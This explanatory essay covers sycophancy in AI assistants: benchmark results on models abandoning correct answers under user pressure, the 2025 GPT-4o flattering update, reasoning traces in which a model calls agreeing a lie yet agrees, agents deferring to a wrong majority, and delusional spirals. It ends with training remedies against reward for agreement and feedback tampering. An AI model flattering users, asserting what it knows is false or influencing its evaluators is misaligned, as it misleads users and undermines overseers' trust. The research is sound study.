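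But the user can be in denial. If Marta dreads the launch, she may give high ratings to answers that blame the rig. An assistant trained on her ratings would then blame the rig too, without any dread of its own.

### How often current systems agree with mistakes

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. One set of tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged that every one of these posters was, but the models approved of the posters' behaviour in 51% of cases. The members may have been mistaken, or harsher than a good adviser would be, but an adviser who approves half the time gives such users little reason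 to reconsider.

Factual questions give a clearer standard. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent commercial models on 100 questions that contained a false assumption and 100 that contained a stereotype. An AI model playing the user then argued for the mistake for up to 25 turns, adapting each objection to the tested model's last reply. Another AI model, acting as judge, recorded a collapse only if the tested model asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own voice.

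| Model | False assumptions, within 5 turns | False assumptions, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

In the tests with false assumptions, these figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model didn't give the correct position at the start. On the rest, the model first gave the correct position and later abandoned it.

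The test was severe, since few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, and the researchers instructed the simulated user never to concede. When they used a fixed script of objections instead, DeepSeek collapsed on 20% of the false assumptions within five turns, compared with 50% when the objections adapted to its replies. The comparison between models is also less certain than it appears in the table, because Claude Sonnet 5 was both a tested model and the judge. A human who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88 of them.

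Emotional appeals preceded a weaker reply 44% of the time, compared with 20% for bad logical arguments and 22% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so part of the gap may come from when it used emotional appeals.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the models resisted stereotypes better because developers specifically train them not to endorse them, while no similar training teaches them to defend a fact against a persistent user. Their experiment doesn't vary the training, so it can't confirm this explanation or show how much of the sycophancy comes from RLHF.

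### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case outside a laboratory began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

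OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

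Users here were rating answers to their own questions, as in the case Shapira and colleagues describe, and the outcome fits their conjecture. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so this isn't a clean test of the conjecture.

OpenAI's checks before the release failed for a related reason. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and measured, among other things, how often they pressed the thumbs-up button. The new training also rewarded a thumbs-up, so the trial judged the model by the same standard that had distorted it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the trial users had liked it.

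A firm that relies on yes men should eventually lose money, as Block argued against Prendergast. With chatbots, the customer is the one being flattered, so competition may instead favour the developer whose product flatters best.

### What a system represents when it agrees

Marta's private decisions about her shares help to show whether she believes what she tells Tomas. Researchers can make a similar check on AI systems that write out their reasoning before they answer, by comparing the reasoning with the answer.

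Tang and colleagues examined the models' reasoning for replies in which they gave in to the user. On the questions with false assumptions, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 83% of these cases for Gemini and DeepSeek, and in 50% for Claude. (GPT-5.6 Terra doesn't reveal its reasoning.) In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, although the sensors detect metal. DeepSeek's reasoning on the twelfth turn described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply agreed with the user and left the correction out.

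Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models choose to please the user. The evidence shows that the correct information was often still available to the system. But a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what produced its answer, and mentioning a fact doesn't prove that the model believes it.

Researchers can also examine activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used activations to build detectors that distinguish true statements from false ones. Telling models to play a historical figure, or training them to imitate one, changed what they said but hardly affected how the detectors classified statements. Training meant to give a model a lasting character began to change those classifications, most clearly in larger models. The experiment concerned role-play, so it doesn't show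 that approval training has the same effect, but it suggests that training can change more than what a model says.

Some studies of sycophancy also find internal changes. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) cites research on multiple-choice questions in which user pressure overrode or erased the signal for the correct answer in the later stages of a network's processing. Ni and Zou therefore looked for a fact the system needs to reach its answer, rather than the answer itself.

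### Agreement among several AI agents

Developers sometimes have several AI agents compare answers over a few rounds, hoping that discussion will correct mistakes, but the agents may copy the majority instead. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) notes that in Solomon Asch's experiments on people, participants who heard everyone else give the same wrong answer went along with it about 32% of the time.

Ni and Zou ran a similar test on four models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They used only questions that an agent had first answered correctly by itself. A question might ask for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", the agent has to connect the church with Spain, although nobody mentions Spain. Three scripted agents then all answer "Rome", and the first agent answers again.

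They searched the agent's activations for the unspoken link, "Spain" in this example, just as it began its second answer. They measured how often the link ranked among the 100 words or word fragments that the activations pointed to most strongly, then subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place. A value of 0 means the link ranked in the top 100 no more often than the unrelated place did. The models' vocabularies contain at least 128,000 words and fragments, so a word is unlikely to rank in the top 100 by chance.

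| Model | Switched to the wrong answer | Trace of the link in agents that switched | Switched when their first answer was hidden | Trace of the link in those agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Many agents that answered "Rome" therefore still represented Spain. This trace remained even when the researchers hid the agents' own first answers from them. Hiding those answers greatly changed what the agents said, however, and raised the smaller Qwen model's rate of switching from 8% to 89%. The designer of a discussion between agents could change how often they agree just by choosing whether each one sees its own earlier answers.

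Finding a trace of Spain in an agent doesn't show that the agent believes the answer is Madrid. Ni and Zou tested whether the trace could still affect the answer by strengthening it in agents that had switched. At the most effective setting, 41% of the smaller Qwen model's answers and 19% of the larger one's began to return to the original, compared with 8% and 9% when the researchers strengthened an unrelated place instead. The intervention had no clear effect on Gemma or Llama. The researchers chose the best setting after seeing the results, so these figures probably overstate how well the method works.

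A low reading is even harder to interpret. When Ni and Zou simply ordered agents to report a given answer, the trace almost disappeared in three of the four models. Llama's reading of 0.03 therefore doesn't show that the majority had changed what the model represented. The study also covers only fairly small models and facts they knew well, which made up 3% to 9% of the collection it drew on.

These experiments provide little evidence about Bénabou's contagion, because the agents had no shared payoff and faced no losses. An agent that defers to three others also resembles Carol in the information cascade, who had good reason to think earlier choices carried information. Deferring makes less sense when the others are copies of one model, since they are likely to share its mistakes.

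Following the majority can also help. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) counted agents' moves to better and worse answers separately. Groups with more moves to better answers did better, but a single move to a worse answer could wipe out the benefit of working together. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a finding by Choi and colleagues that debate was no more accurate than combining independent answers by the same method. When Ni and Zou let copies of a model debate freely, a vote based on the agents' activations was no more accurate after the first round of discussion than a vote based on what they said.

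### When a user's false belief grows

An assistant that agrees with a user can change what the user thinks, and that change then affects the user's next question. Journalists have described people who became convinced over weeks of conversation that they had made a great mathematical discovery or were living in a false universe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

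To restate their model with Marta's battery, suppose the battery is sound but she starts out 50% sure of that. In each round she tells a chatbot what she thinks, and if she is 70% sure that the battery is sound, there is a 70% chance that she says so. The chatbot has two new pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time, and it reports on one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports what she just said, making up evidence if necessary.

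Marta assumes that the chatbot is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule. Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so 12 more reports on one side than on the other make her over 99% sure. If the chatbot is always sycophantic, it only confirms what she says, and in half of the simulated conversations she ends up almost certain of the false belief.

Restricting the chatbot to real evidence helps but does not solve the problem. If Marta says the battery is faulty, at least one of the two pieces of evidence will support her 64% of the time, whereas an impartial chatbot would support her 40% of the time. If she says it is sound, the chatbot can support her 84% of the time. These distortions cancel out while she is undecided. But once her confidence that the battery is sound falls below about 29%, she says it is faulty so often that most of the reports she hears support that claim. Starting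 from 50%, she falls below that point after hearing three more discouraging reports than encouraging ones.

Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates from its replies how often it is. She is much safer, but a moderately sycophantic chatbot still misleads her more often than an impartial one does. A chatbot that flatters her all the time is easier to detect. For this user, selectively chosen facts are more dangerous than invented evidence, because they leave fewer signs of bias.

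The result doesn't depend on denial or a wish to believe. The uninformed user makes the same mistake as the teams in Suvorov and colleagues' experiment, who treated selected news as typical. Real users may do worse than the informed user, since Thaler's receivers hardly adjusted for senders' incentives even when they knew about them. But the user in the model has no other source of information, while Marta could ask Ines. The simulations show that such spirals can happen but don't measure how common they are.

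*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations between chatbots and users with delusions. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as having great significance. The logs can't show whether less flattering replies would have prevented the delusions.

The causal evidence is better for smaller changes in belief. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. After one eight-turn conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% higher on how right they had been, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another of their experiments, people responded similarly to the same advice whether they thought it came from a person or an AI system.

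Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbots more, rated their answers higher and were more willing to use them again. If developers train on such ratings, a flattering answer makes the user more confident in her view, she then rates the answer as correct, and training rewards the model for it.

### Whose beliefs set the reward under each remedy

Developers can reward answers without relying on a human rater when the answers can be checked against facts. A program can test whether code works or a mathematical proof is valid, and the result doesn't depend on what the user hoped. The only beliefs that still affect the reward are those of whoever wrote the test, and Shapira and colleagues treat any remaining reward for agreement as a mistake in the test's design. No program can check most advice about a quarrel, or about a battery that nobody has sold yet. Developers therefore combine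 rewards from factual tests with rewards for human approval, and the GPT-4o update shows that the balance between them matters.

Another approach is to have someone other than the user rate the answer. The reward then depends on the rater's beliefs, so it matters how many raters share the user's mistake. Suppose people who share it prefer the answer that agrees with the user 90% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 20% of the time.

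| Who rates the answer | How often they prefer agreement | Bonus for agreeing (b) |
|---|---|---|
| The user, who holds the false belief | 90% | +2.2 |
| Independent raters, 30% of whom share it | 41% | −0.4 |
| Independent raters, 60% of whom share it | 62% | +0.5 |

Using independent raters turns the bonus for agreeing with a user's false belief into a penalty when the belief is uncommon, but only shrinks the bonus when most people hold the belief. Developers could also hide the user's opinion from the raters so that they can't reward agreement out of politeness. The raters would still prefer answers that match their own views, and some answers are hard to judge without knowing what the user said.

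Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing such agreement while changing the trained system as little as possible. In the example with Marta, that penalty is b. It would keep the assistant's rate of agreement at 25%, its level before training, so it would not remove sycophancy that was already there.

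The method needs a detector that recognises both stated and implied agreement. Developers also have to know which of the users' beliefs are false, or they will penalise answers for agreeing with true ones. This part of the reward therefore depends on the beliefs of the people who label the training questions. The model might also learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version in full training, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of several answers. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI has since adopted a reward aimed at sycophancy for GPT-5.

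Written principles replace the raters' preferences with rules, which another AI model can apply when it scores answers. The reward then depends on the rule writers' beliefs and on how the judging model interprets the rules. If human approval also shaped the judging model, it may bring back some of the bias. Written principles affect training only if the rewards enforce them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models already had a section against sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI later acknowledged that it also needed strong tests of whether models met its stated goals.

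A system's actions can influence the person who evaluates them, which can give the system an incentive to tamper with its own feedback. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval in 2020 to remove this incentive. The system takes one action, but the evaluator rates another, which the system has drawn independently from the same options. An action that distorts the evaluator's judgement then gains no special advantage, because the distorted rating goes to the other action.

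This could weaken an assistant's incentive to talk a user into a belief and then get a high rating for agreeing with it. If the assistant spent twenty messages persuading Marta that the rig was faulty, her rating would apply to an answer chosen separately from those messages. Her approval would still set the reward, though, so if she believed the rig was faulty before the conversation began, she could keep giving the highest ratings to answers that blamed it.
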